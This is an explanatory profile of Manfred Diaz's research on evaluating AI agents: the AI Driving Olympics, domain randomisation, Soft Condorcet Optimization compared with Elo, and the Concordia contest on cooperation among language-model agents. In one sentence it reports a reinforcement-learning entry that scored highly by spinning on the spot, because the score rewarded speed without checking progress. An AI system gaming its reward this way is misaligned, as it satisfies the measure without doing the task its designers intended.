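# Manfred Diaz on evaluating AI agents with social choice and on norms of appropriateness

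## Manfred Diaz's path from robot contests to the evaluation of general agents

Manfred Diaz is a machine-learning researcher who works on how to train and evaluate AI agents, largely with ideas from economics, game theory and social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective decision or ranking). He completed his doctorate in 2025 at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the University of Montreal. He did much of his later work with researchers at Google DeepMind, including Joel Leibo and Marc Lanctot. That work covers how to rank AI agents by treating tests as voters, whether agents that run on language models cooperate with strangers, and how people and machines judge which behaviour is appropriate.

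Diaz came to research from software engineering. His curriculum vitae lists a computer science degree from the Universidad de las Ciencias Informáticas in Havana, completed in 2010, followed by several jobs as a software architect and lead developer. In 2016 he began a master's at Concordia University in Montreal (no relation to the Concordia simulation software in his later papers). In September 2018 he began a doctorate under the roboticist Liam Paull. He announced on his website on 6 May 2025 that he had defended his thesis, *Machine Learning Through The Science of The Artificial*. The title recalls *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a 1969 book by Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI. In the biography at the top of the site, Diaz is still a final-year candidate, and he lists no later post on the site.

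### What a benchmark score leaves out

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in its situation and chooses actions, such as steering a robot down a lane or haggling over a price. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a rule for scoring them. The field relies heavily on benchmarks because they make systems comparable. But a score only measures how an agent did on the tests somebody chose, and people usually want to know how good the agent is in general, including in conditions nobody tried. Researchers call success in unseen conditions generalisation.

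General agents are systems meant to perform many different tasks, so evaluating them also requires combining results across those tasks. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, which Diaz co-wrote with Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, starts from this problem. Suppose one test yields a percentage of correct answers, another yields points in a video game and a third yields seconds to the finish. These results have no common unit, so their average depends on how somebody rescaled them. It also depends on how many near-copies of each test were included.

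Diaz ran into the first of these troubles, generalisation, in a very physical form at the end of 2018.

### The AI Driving Olympics

The AI Driving Olympics, or AI-DO, was a contest for self-driving software on miniature robot cars. Its first edition ended with a live final in Montreal in December 2018, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Diaz co-organised the contest and is sixth of 17 authors on the paper about it, *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019). In it, Zilly, Tani and colleagues explain the organisers' complaint that machine-learning researchers like to cite robotics as an application but test almost everything in simulation, where they don't have to deal with delays, weak processors or bad light.

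The contest took place in Duckietown, a model town that anyone can build from interlocking road tiles. A written specification fixes the lane markings, signs and traffic lights. Each car, a Duckiebot, carries a fish-eye camera, two motors, a battery pack and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with one gigabyte of memory. Duckietown is useful for benchmarking because two laboratories can build the same town and set the same driving problem, which they could hardly do with a real street.

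The contest had three tasks. In the easiest, the car had to follow the right-hand lane around a closed track. The next added stationary obstacles, such as other vehicles. In the hardest, entrants wrote a dispatcher that decided where to send each taxi in a fleet, with the aim of reducing both customers' waiting time and the distance taxis drove empty. The taxis' steering was assumed to work. For lane following, the organisers ranked entries by median distance over five runs and broke ties using survival time, drift from the centre line and time outside the permitted zones.

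The plan had three stages. Entrants would first submit their programs to an online simulator. Good entries would then run on standard hardware in "robotariums", Duckietowns with equipment to run and score the robots automatically, and the best would drive live. Every entrant packed their program into a Docker container, a sealed bundle of software that behaves the same on any computer, so that the same code could steer a simulated car or a real one. The robotariums were not ready in time, so the organisers ran the best simulator entries on the real robots by hand, and most entrants had little chance to try their code on hardware before it was judged there.

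Around 110 people sent in about 2,000 submissions, nearly all for plain lane following, so the organisers limited the final to that task and invited the top five teams from the simulator. Each finalist's program drove from five starting positions while a judge counted the tiles the car crossed and the seconds before it left the lane. Two of the five teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward.

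| Finalist, best in simulation first | Approach | Tiles crossed in rounds 1 to 5 | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | Builds a local map of the road and steers along it | 1, 1, 1, 12, 3 | 37 |
| SAIC Moscow | Reinforcement learning with a simple controller | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 |
| Team JetBrains | Reinforcement learning | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 29 |
| Jon Plante | Finds the lane lines, looks up a preset command | 2, 0, 3, 1, 3 | 34 |
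| Vincent Mai | Retunes the organisers' classical program | 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | 23 |

Gao won with 18 tiles, but 12 of those came from one run in round four. None of the other 24 runs got past three tiles, and four crossed none. Without round four, Plante would have led Gao by eight tiles to six, so the live result is weak evidence about whose program was best. Simulation results were also a poor guide to performance on the real robots. JetBrains placed third of five in simulation but last on the real robots, while Plante placed fourth in simulation and crossed nine tiles in the live contest.

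Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2020) promise a "frank assessment" in the abstract of their published chapter, and they deliver one. They attribute the short runs to differences between the simulator and the real town, such as the lighting and the cheering crowd. Mai had a Duckiebot to practise on, but his colour detection still suffered under the venue's lights, and his motor settings did not carry over to the robot he drove that day. The most damaging fact is that Duckietown's lane-following program, which had worked on real robots since 2016, did badly in the simulator. Selecting programs by their simulator results therefore advanced some that failed on hardware and would have excluded one that worked. The organisers conceded that they had no measure of the gap between the simulator and reality.

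Some of the contest's other faults are common in benchmarks. The simulator stage scored each entry on 20 episodes on a single map, which the organisers said was too few for statistical significance. There were no hidden tests, and others could download every submission. Programs that needed expensive computers had an advantage, though the organisers had wanted the reverse. The rules kept changing, sometimes close to the deadline. The first version of the distance score rewarded speed without checking for progress down the lane, so one entrant's reinforcement-learning program earned a high score by spinning on the spot as fast as it could. For the second edition, Zilly and colleagues planned hidden tests, more maps, more varied lighting and working robotariums. Diaz stayed on as a co-organiser for both 2019 editions.

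### From random simulators to economics

The Moscow team had already tried domain randomisation, the standard remedy for the gap, and found it insufficient. The method randomly changes the simulator's settings (friction, motor strength, colours) before each training episode, in the hope that the real world will look to the agent like one more variation. Within months of the final, four of the AI-DO authors and a fifth colleague asked in *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) whether all those variations are equally useful for training. In a simulated moon-landing game, they varied the engine's strength from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained evenly on all of it.

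Usually nobody knows in advance which settings are the hard ones, so the method has to find them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's runs in the default simulator from its runs in altered ones, and the program that picks the settings earns the reward

$$r_D = \log D_\psi(y \mid \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is a run in altered simulator $i$ and $D_\psi$ is, roughly, the discriminator's confidence that the run came from an altered simulator. The picker therefore seeks out settings where the agent behaves unusually. Once the agent masters them the difference fades, and the picker moves on. On two real robot arms, with 125 trials per method in each condition, agents trained this way did as well as or better than those trained on uniform variation, and their results were more consistent. The weak point is that unusual behaviour only stands in for useful difficulty. When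 the authors let engine strength fall as low as 6, where landing is close to impossible, the picker fixed on the hopeless cases and the agent learned badly until they narrowed the range by hand.

A picker that looks for an agent's weak spots is much like an opponent, and three years later Diaz made the game explicit. In *Generalization Games for Reinforcement Learning*, Diaz, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) recast the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning as a game with three players. The agent chooses actions. Nature chooses how the world starts out and how it responds, which covers domain randomisation and related methods. The third player is a principal, a term from mechanism design, the branch of economics about setting rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. The principal can change the other two players' rewards, which covers methods that vary the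 reward. The evidence is a single preliminary experiment in a workshop paper, in which a simplified version of the scheme matched, and sometimes beat, the best existing methods on unseen tasks with almost a hundred times fewer samples.

Diaz returned to the principal in "Milnor-Myerson Games and The Principles of Artificial Principal-Agent Problems", which he wrote with Leibo and Paull for *Finding the Frame*, an August 2024 RLC workshop on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates work to another whose interests may differ, as an owner does with a manager. In *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, Diaz describes Milnor-Myerson games as a multiplayer structure "at the core of machine learning" and applies them to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and to large language models. The games are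 presumably named after John Milnor, who wrote on games against nature, and Roger Myerson, a theorist of mechanism design.

*Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti, 2024) treats pieces of training experience, rather than people or programs, as the players in a cooperative game. A teacher program decides what a learner program sees next, and Diaz and his colleagues conjecture that steady progress requires lessons that do not interfere with one another. They treat the lessons as members of a coalition, estimate how much each contributes to the learner's performance, and give the more valuable ones a larger share of the curriculum. This produced usable curricula in some cases where the ordinary teacher program struggled.

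The general claim behind these papers is one Diaz makes on his website, that problems at the foundations of machine learning mirror problems in economics, game theory, mechanism design and social choice. In February 2025 Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris about the connections between AI and economics. Diaz replied on the social network Bluesky that the relationship goes deeper than that: "it's profound, historical, and foundational". The papers are good evidence that the mathematics carries over, since familiar training methods are special cases of games that economists would recognise. There is less evidence that this leads to better agents, because the experiments on that question are few and small.

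### Who wrote what

The game-theoretic programme is the part of Diaz's record most clearly his own. He is first author on the 2022 paper about generalisation, the Milnor-Myerson paper and the curriculum paper, and in machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work.

Diaz is one of many authors on his better-known later papers. He is sixth of ten on Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method for rating agents that won a best-paper award at AAMAS 2025, a conference on autonomous agents, and third of fourteen on the 2024 theory of appropriateness. He is also third of 18 main authors on *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which lists notable contest participants separately. A 2025 essay on living with lasting disagreement has six authors, with Leibo first. Diaz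 wrote "we argue" when summarising its argument on his site, so he evidently stands behind it, but the wording and emphasis are the group's. He also helped prepare an AAMAS 2025 tutorial on evaluating general agents, which Lanctot, Kate Larson and Ian Gemp presented.

*A Propos of Soft Condorcet Optimization and The Elo Rating System* is the only one of the later texts that Diaz signed alone. It is a set of working notes on how Soft Condorcet Optimization differs from Elo, the chess rating system that many people now use to rank language models. Diaz wrote the notes to answer a question that came up while the group was developing Soft Condorcet Optimization, and he warns that they are "still very much work in progress".

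## Ranking agents by treating tests as votes

Most voting rules use only the order in which each voter ranks the candidates, because there is no common unit for adding up how much different voters like them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to AI agents and calls it Voting-as-Evaluation, or VasE. Each task acts as a voter and ranks the agents from best to worst, so scores from different tasks don't have to be converted to a common scale. Where agents play each other, each game is a vote on the agents that took part. Diaz is not among the paper's nine authors, but his later work on ranking starts from their proposal.

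The paper on Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) gives an example in which three agents take five tests. Two tests rank them A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B.

| Pair | Tests won |
|---|---|
| C against A | 3 to 2 |
| C against B | 3 to 2 |
| A against B | 5 to 0 |

C beats each rival head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

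Condorcet consistency is one of the known properties an evaluator gets by borrowing a voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues discuss two others at length. Under clone consistency, adding near-copies of an agent does not change the ranking. Under population consistency, if two separate sets of tests agree on a winner, the combined set has the same winner. No deterministic rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent, so anyone choosing such a rule has to decide which property matters more. The VasE paper favoured maximal lotteries, a rule that returns probabilities over the leading agents and has all three properties. The Kemeny-Young method, which SCO approximates, has only Condorcet consistency.

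Voting does not settle which tests should count. If somebody adds a copy of each of the two tests that favour A, A beats C by 4 to 3. Lanctot and colleagues accept this sensitivity on purpose, because an evaluator could not give an important test more weight under a rule that ignored copies. That is a fair defence, but whoever assembles the benchmark must still judge which tests to include and how much weight to give each. Rankings also discard margins, so the votes would be the same even if C won its three tests narrowly and lost the other two badly.

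The voters here are tests, whereas a separate line of research uses social choice to combine people's values when training a model. For example, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) is about whose preferences count in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers training with people's judgements. Lanctot and colleagues mention alignment in the SCO paper only as future work.

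### What Elo does with the same five tests

The AAMAS 2025 tutorial that Diaz helped prepare covers statistics, probabilistic models such as Elo, and game theory as well as voting. Statistical methods help evaluators choose a summary of the scores and judge how far to trust it, but they do not give the scores a common unit.

Nash averaging, the main game-theoretic method, treats evaluation as a contest in which one player picks an agent and an opponent picks the task on which agents do worst. Each agent's rating is its expected score against the opponent's equilibrium mix of tasks. Adding copies of agents or tasks doesn't change the result. However, Lanctot and colleagues point out that the scores must be comparable, that the opponent may use only a few of the tasks, and that the ratings can shift considerably when the set of agents changes.

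Elo is the usual choice. It gives each agent $i$ a rating $\theta_i$ and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Applying Elo to the five tests means counting each pair of agents in each vote as a game. A has seven wins, C six and B two. The best-fitting ratings put A first at about 1.55, followed by C at about 1.24 and B at 0. One unit here is about 174 points on the scale chess federations use. With these ratings, Elo predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, although A lost to C in three of the five tests.

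A leads only because B is included. Without B, which no test ranks first, C leads A by three wins to two. When every pair meets equally often, Elo ranks agents by total wins. For complete rankings, this gives the same order as the Borda count, a points system for elections, so the disagreement here between Elo and Condorcet's criterion is a very old one. There is a case for ranking A first, because it is never worse than second, while C is last in two tests. Somebody who needs one agent for all five jobs might well prefer A. Elo's wrong prediction about A and C is harder to defend, since Elo is meant to predict results.

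Near-copies of an agent can make such errors much larger. In another example, Lanctot and colleagues suppose that A truly beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at about 63%.

### From Kemeny-Young to Soft Condorcet Optimization

The Kemeny-Young method scores every possible ranking by counting, across all votes, the pairs that the ranking puts in the opposite order. This count is the total Kendall-tau distance, and the ranking with the lowest total wins. For the five tests, the winner is C > A > B with a total of 4, followed by A > C > B with 5 and A > B > C with 6. The other three rankings have totals between 9 and 11.

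A statistical argument supports this rule. If each vote is a noisy copy of a single true ranking, with more distant copies less likely, then the Kemeny-Young ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate, the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. That assumption fits repeated games between the same players better than it fits a mixed benchmark, where a coding test and a translation test may disagree because they measure different abilities.

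The practical trouble is the number of rankings. Ten agents have about 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have more than two quintillion. Lanctot and colleagues designed SCO to avoid that search by looking for ratings, then sorting the agents by rating. Their starting point is a discrete loss, which adds 1 whenever a vote $v$ puts $a$ above $b$ but the ratings put $b$ above $a$:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{v}\ \sum_{a \succ_v b}\mathbf{1}[\theta_b>\theta_a].$$

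This is just the total Kendall-tau distance again. Ratings of 30 for C, 20 for A and 10 for B give a loss of 4. But small changes in the ratings usually leave the loss exactly where it was, so an optimiser cannot tell which way to move. The next step replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=\sum_{v}\ \sum_{a \succ_v b}\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

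The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradual the curve is. A low temperature keeps the smooth loss close to the true count of disagreements, while a higher one gives the optimiser a gentler slope.

The paper's theorem says that if there is a Condorcet winner, its rating is at the top of the permitted range wherever the smooth loss reaches its minimum. The example shows why. With $\tau=1$, the pairs that involve C contribute

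$$4+\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_C)+\sigma(\theta_B-\theta_C),$$

and raising C's rating lowers both sigmoid terms, whatever the other ratings are. The same holds for any agent with a majority over every rival. Without a limit C's rating would rise for ever, so the authors keep ratings within a range, by default 0 to 100.

Lanctot and colleagues note in their appendix that the theorem allows ties, so other agents may share the top rating. In the five-test example, this happens when the range is narrower than about 2.9 times the temperature, because A then reaches the upper limit along with C. With a temperature of 1, a range from −1.5 to 1.5 is just wide enough to separate them, giving C 1.5 and A 1.394. The default range is also wide enough to avoid a tie in this example.

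The authors offer three ways to find the ratings:

- **Gradient descent on the smooth loss** nudges the ratings downhill, using a batch of votes at a time or even a single game. The loss has an irregular shape, so the method can stop somewhere other than the true minimum.
- **Sigmoidal programming** searches systematically and comes with a guarantee of getting within a set tolerance of the minimum. It may take exponential time, and in practice it became numerically unstable with five or more agents.
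- **The Fenchel-Young loss** comes from adding random noise to the ratings, sorting them and comparing each agent's position with its position in the vote. This loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so gradient descent reliably reaches the bottom. But it counts how many places an agent is out, and in the five-test example it puts A first, as Elo does.

The theorem covers only the first two, which use the smooth loss, and not the third, which gave the best result on the largest data set.

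### The AAMAS 2025 experiments

Lanctot and colleagues compared SCO's rankings with exact Kemeny-Young rankings on 865 data sets from PrefLib, a public archive of rankings from elections, sport and other sources. Each data set had at most ten alternatives, few enough to compute the exact ranking. SCO approximated the exact rankings very closely. When the data sets were grouped by number of alternatives, its average distance from the exact ranking ranged from 0 to 0.043, where 1 would be a complete reversal. The largest average distance was for six alternatives, where SCO misordered about two-thirds of a pair out of 15 on average.

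On larger data sets, it is only possible to make a weaker check of whether SCO ranks the Condorcet winner first when there is one. With gradient descent, it did so in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, for up to 500 alternatives. (The paper's discussion gives the lower figure as 96%, which does not match its table.) Above 500 alternatives, the rate fell to 56%, so the theorem does not reliably predict what the algorithm returns at that size.

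The next experiment tested how SCO, Elo and five voting rules handle missing data. The voting rules were approval, Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries. The authors simulated 20 agents with known skill in four-player contests, adding random noise to each performance, and ran 200 simulations at each of several tournament lengths. When at least 59% of the possible pairs had never met, SCO came closest to the true order. SCO and Elo were comparable when opponents were random, but SCO did better when the simulation matched agents of similar skill, as many gaming sites do.

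The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, played online by 52,958 people between 2008 and 2019. Each of 50 random splits used 28,049 games to fit rankings and the other 3,000 to test how well those rankings predicted the finishing order. A seven-player result contains 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average.

| Method | Average pairs wrong out of 21 |
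|---|---|
| SCO, Fenchel-Young loss | 8.05 |
| SCO, smooth loss | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland voting | 8.34 |
| Plurality voting | 8.57 |

SCO's lead over Elo is about a quarter of a pair per game, or a little over one percentage point. Even this somewhat overstates the lead, because the SCO figures are the lowest points on a curve of test error that later rose again, and the authors used the test games to find them. A fair trial would have chosen the stopping point on separate data. Still, SCO's ability to run at this size is impressive, since ranked pairs and maximal lotteries could not.

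### Diaz's notes on upsets

Elo and SCO both pass rating differences through the same curve. In his working notes, Diaz separates them by comparing what each method does after a single result, "$i$ beat $j$". Elo raises the winner's rating, and lowers the loser's, by an amount proportional to

$$1-\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

SCO multiplies that amount by $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, the chance that Elo would have given the winner beforehand. Diaz calls this factor a damping coefficient.

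| Winner's rating minus loser's | Elo step | SCO step |
|---|---|---|
| −3, a large upset | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0, an even match | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3, an expected win | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Elo treats a large upset as strong evidence that the ratings are wrong. SCO gives it little weight, because a single comparison can never add more than 1 to the loss, however far apart the ratings are. In the five-test example, once B is far below the others, A's five wins over B barely affect the ratings any further, and C's 3 to 2 result against A decides the top place. This protects the ranking from freak results, but it also slows the rise of a strong newcomer who starts with a very low rating.

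Diaz also shows that at Elo's best fit, each agent's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. He concludes that two agents with the same win-loss record must get the same rating. This holds for both three-agent examples in his notes, where every pair meets five times, but it fails when schedules differ. Suppose A splits ten games evenly with a strong opponent, C splits ten evenly with a weak one, and the strong opponent beats the weak one nine times out of ten. A and C have identical records, but Elo gives A the strong opponent's rating and C the weak one's, which makes A a 90% favourite over C. Adjusting for the quality of opposition is one of Elo's strengths, and Elo could not do this if the proposition were true as Diaz states it.

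His other objection is that the matrix of comparisons behind Elo is always singular (it has no inverse), so a standard theorem about reliable estimation does not apply. Part of the explanation is harmless. Adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction, so the data can only determine differences between ratings. If B's rating is fixed at 0 in the five-test example, the matrix for the other two agents is

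$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-5\\-5&10\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a determinant of 75 and is perfectly invertible. Real problems remain when two groups of players never meet, or when somebody never loses and the best-fitting rating is infinite. But SCO's loss also depends only on differences, so the singular matrix is no reason to prefer SCO. Beside his description of where SCO settles, Diaz has left himself a note asking why those points should be better than Elo's.

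### How SCO has fared since

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the SCO paper, is the most direct later test. It compares methods by how little data they need to reach a good ranking. In each round, a method receives two agents' scores on one task and updates its ranking. The error score runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged here over 10,000 rounds.

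| Method | Simulated tasks, full ranking | Atari, full ranking | Atari, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| Plain average of scores | 0.002 | 0.260 | 0.242 |

Elo did slightly better than SCO on the simulated tasks, even though Lanctot and colleagues generated them from the model SCO assumes, in which votes scatter around a true ranking by Kendall-tau distance. SCO did clearly better on data from eight agents playing 57 Atari games. But nobody knows the true ranking for those agents, so the researchers measured error against the ranking with the smallest average Kendall-tau distance to the games' rankings, which is the ranking SCO is designed to approximate. The Atari result therefore shows that SCO approaches this ranking quickly, but not that the ranking is correct. Lanctot and colleagues call Elo "a consistently reliable choice".

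The plain average's results are the best evidence in the table for using votes. It did very well when the simulated scores shared a scale, but terribly on Atari, even with every game rescaled to 0–100. Votes lose information by discarding the margins between scores, but using margins that aren't comparable can be much worse.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used SCO to compare 16 game-playing algorithms, treating the ranking from each of more than 400 games as a ballot. Lanctot is a co-author of this paper too, so it is not independent adoption of SCO. The ratings all fell between about 490 and 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On 360 computer-generated games, the new algorithms averaged only 10 points higher than a standard method (509 against 499), but they ranked above it in 70% of the games. Unlike an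 Elo gap, an SCO gap does not translate into a chance of winning, so readers of an SCO table also need the head-to-head percentages, which Li and colleagues included.

Other researchers have treated tests as votes without using SCO. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of how well models extract facts from medical reports, ranks the models by the Kemeny-Young method, with each metric or use case as a voter.

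None of these methods removes the problem of cycles. If most tests rank A above B, most rank B above C and most rank C above A, there is no Condorcet winner, and any single ranking contradicts some majority. SCO still returns a single ranking. In *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, Alqithami (2026) proposes returning a set of leaders instead. One such set, the top cycle, contains every agent that can reach every other agent through a chain of majority wins, so in a three-way cycle all three are leaders.

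This answers the objection in principle, but the method for learning such sets from incomplete data is still weak. In simulated contests with 24 alternatives, Alqithami found that the method's predictions overlapped with the correct set more than those of two competing neural networks, but matched it exactly only about 1% of the time. Simpler methods based on counting wins did better on 36 sets of real human rankings, though 33 of those had a single leader anyway. Cycles may be more common among game-playing agents, and Lanctot and colleagues cite examples of cycles from Go programs and human chess.

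## The Concordia contest as a test of cooperation with strangers

Ranking agents on cooperation requires good results, which are hard to collect because how well an agent cooperates depends on its partners. Two copies of one program may cooperate perfectly with each other but fail with any other partner. In the contest paper, Smith and colleagues, including Diaz, set out to measure whether a language-model agent can find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners in situations its designer has not seen.

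The situations are mixed-motive, meaning the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two merchants haggling over apples both gain from a deal, but they want different prices. This differs from chess, where the players have no common interest, and from rowing in a crew, where the rowers' interests don't conflict.

The Concordia contest's design comes from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a 2023 competition that used four of these worlds. In one of them, Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody keeps a shared river clean, but agents earn rewards only by collecting apples. The organisers scored entries in 51 unseen scenarios among unfamiliar agents. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline, some with hand-written rules. The Concordia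 contest kept this structure but used text instead of pixels.

### The game master

Concordia is an open-source library for simulations in which characters act by describing in plain English what they want to do. A game master, itself run by a language model, simulates the world. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed this arrangement from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons.

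The game master sends each character a written observation. The character's program retrieves relevant memories, condenses them into a short text and prompts its language model for the character's next action, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then decides whether the attempt succeeds, resolves any conflict with other characters' attempts, and writes a statement of what happened.

If the game used only free narration, a character could declare himself rich. The game master therefore also tracks certain quantities, such as each character's money, and can block a purchase that a character cannot afford. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) later redesigned the game master in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, building it from the same interchangeable parts as the characters so that a user can set it up for strict testing or for storytelling.

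### Residents and visitors

Each test scenario combines a substrate (the rules of a situation) with a background population of co-players. The agent under test, called the focal agent, meets these co-players in one of two modes.

In resident mode, most of the characters run the focal agent's strategy and a minority run a background strategy. If the minority is cooperative, this tests whether cooperation stays stable. If it is selfish, this tests whether the majority can prevent it from making everyone worse off. In visitor mode, the proportions are reversed, so the focal agent has to work out how the majority cooperates and fit in, even if its own habits are different but equally cooperative. An agent that can only work with copies of itself should do much worse as a visitor.

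The contest used five substrates. Before it began, the organisers tagged each one with the skills they expected it to demand.

| Substrate | Situation | Skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
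| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour collective action | Workers decide whether to strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

In the labour substrate, workers facing wage cuts choose over several days whether to strike or work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages, which benefits everyone, including those who kept working. Each worker is therefore tempted to keep earning while the others strike. A labour organiser also takes part, and workers gain reputations and influence one another. A visitor may be among committed strikers or among people who will never strike, and has to find out which before giving up much pay.

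The game master turns the workers' stated intentions into events, and the scenario's scoring rule turns the outcome into a number. Because scenarios pay on different scales, Smith and colleagues rescaled every raw score $x$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in that scenario. If a worker could finish anywhere from 0 to 40 and finished with 17, the score would be 0.425.

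The contest scored agents on their own outcomes, as assessed by a language model, whereas the score in the formal protocol depends on the proportion of players who cooperate jointly. The two measures agree only where an agent needs mutual gain to do well. The organisers designed most scenarios that way, but they deliberately included some uncooperative populations, where a good score may only mean that the agent refused to be exploited.

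### What 25 teams achieved with one small model

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, so an agent's policy was

$$\pi=\text{LLM}(f(o)),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $f$ is the entrant's code, which could store memories, do arithmetic or choose what to ask the model. This kept wealthier teams from winning by paying for a better model. After about two months of development on public scenarios, the organisers tested the agents on 14 held-out ones.

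The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied widely by scenario, and in one the average approached 0.9. The main baseline was a ready-made "rational agent". Fifteen entries ranked above it by Elo, but only five were better by a statistically clear margin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an organisers' report from March 2025, also gives fifteen as the number of entries that beat the highest baseline.

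Scores were lower where the organisers had expected social skill to matter. According to Smith and colleagues, persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points.

### The winner changed with the opponents

The organisers ranked agents by Elo, then checked the result with three voting rules: Iterative Maximal Lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs. The leading agents went on to play each other in a cross-play final. The paper gives the number of finalists as both five and six. Its appendix tables list six: the top five entries by Elo and the rational agent.

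| Agent | First phase, Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

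The same three agents led under every method in the final, as Smith and colleagues write, but their claim does not hold for the first phase, where Megamind was the only agent in the top three under all four methods. The eventual winner, cgcal, ranged from second to eighth under those methods and fell to 13th under a fifth, experimental method that counts each run as a separate election.

The agreement in the final is also weaker support than it looks. The finalists' Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each agent beat every agent below it head to head. Without cycles, all three voting rules must return the same order, so they count as one check on Elo rather than three. Elo agreed with them on the top three but ranked the baseline above Megamind, even though Megamind had beaten the baseline head to head.

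Megamind's fall from first to last by Elo is the most informative result. Its designers gave it several "expert" personalities and had it choose one to suit its opponents, which worked well in the first phase but badly against the other finalists. The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground with the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit. But it reached the final only six Elo points ahead of the best entry that didn't qualify, a gap at which the higher-rated agent is expected to win about 51% of the time, so a few different results in the first phase could have eliminated it.

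### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be overfitting, which would mean the agents had learned the public scenarios rather than how to cooperate. Holding scenarios back was therefore worthwhile, but 14 variations on five situations are a small sample of social life.

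The skill findings are shakier. There are eight tags but only five substrates, so the data cannot separate the effects of all eight. Coordination, hidden information and social networks occur only in the pub substrate, so agents may have struggled there for any of those three reasons, or because of something else about choosing pubs. Every substrate except haggling carries the persuasion tag, so the persuasion effect is largely a comparison between haggling and everything else. The regression still produces a separate estimate for each tag, but these estimates depend partly on its prior assumptions. The organisers did fix the tags before the contest, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

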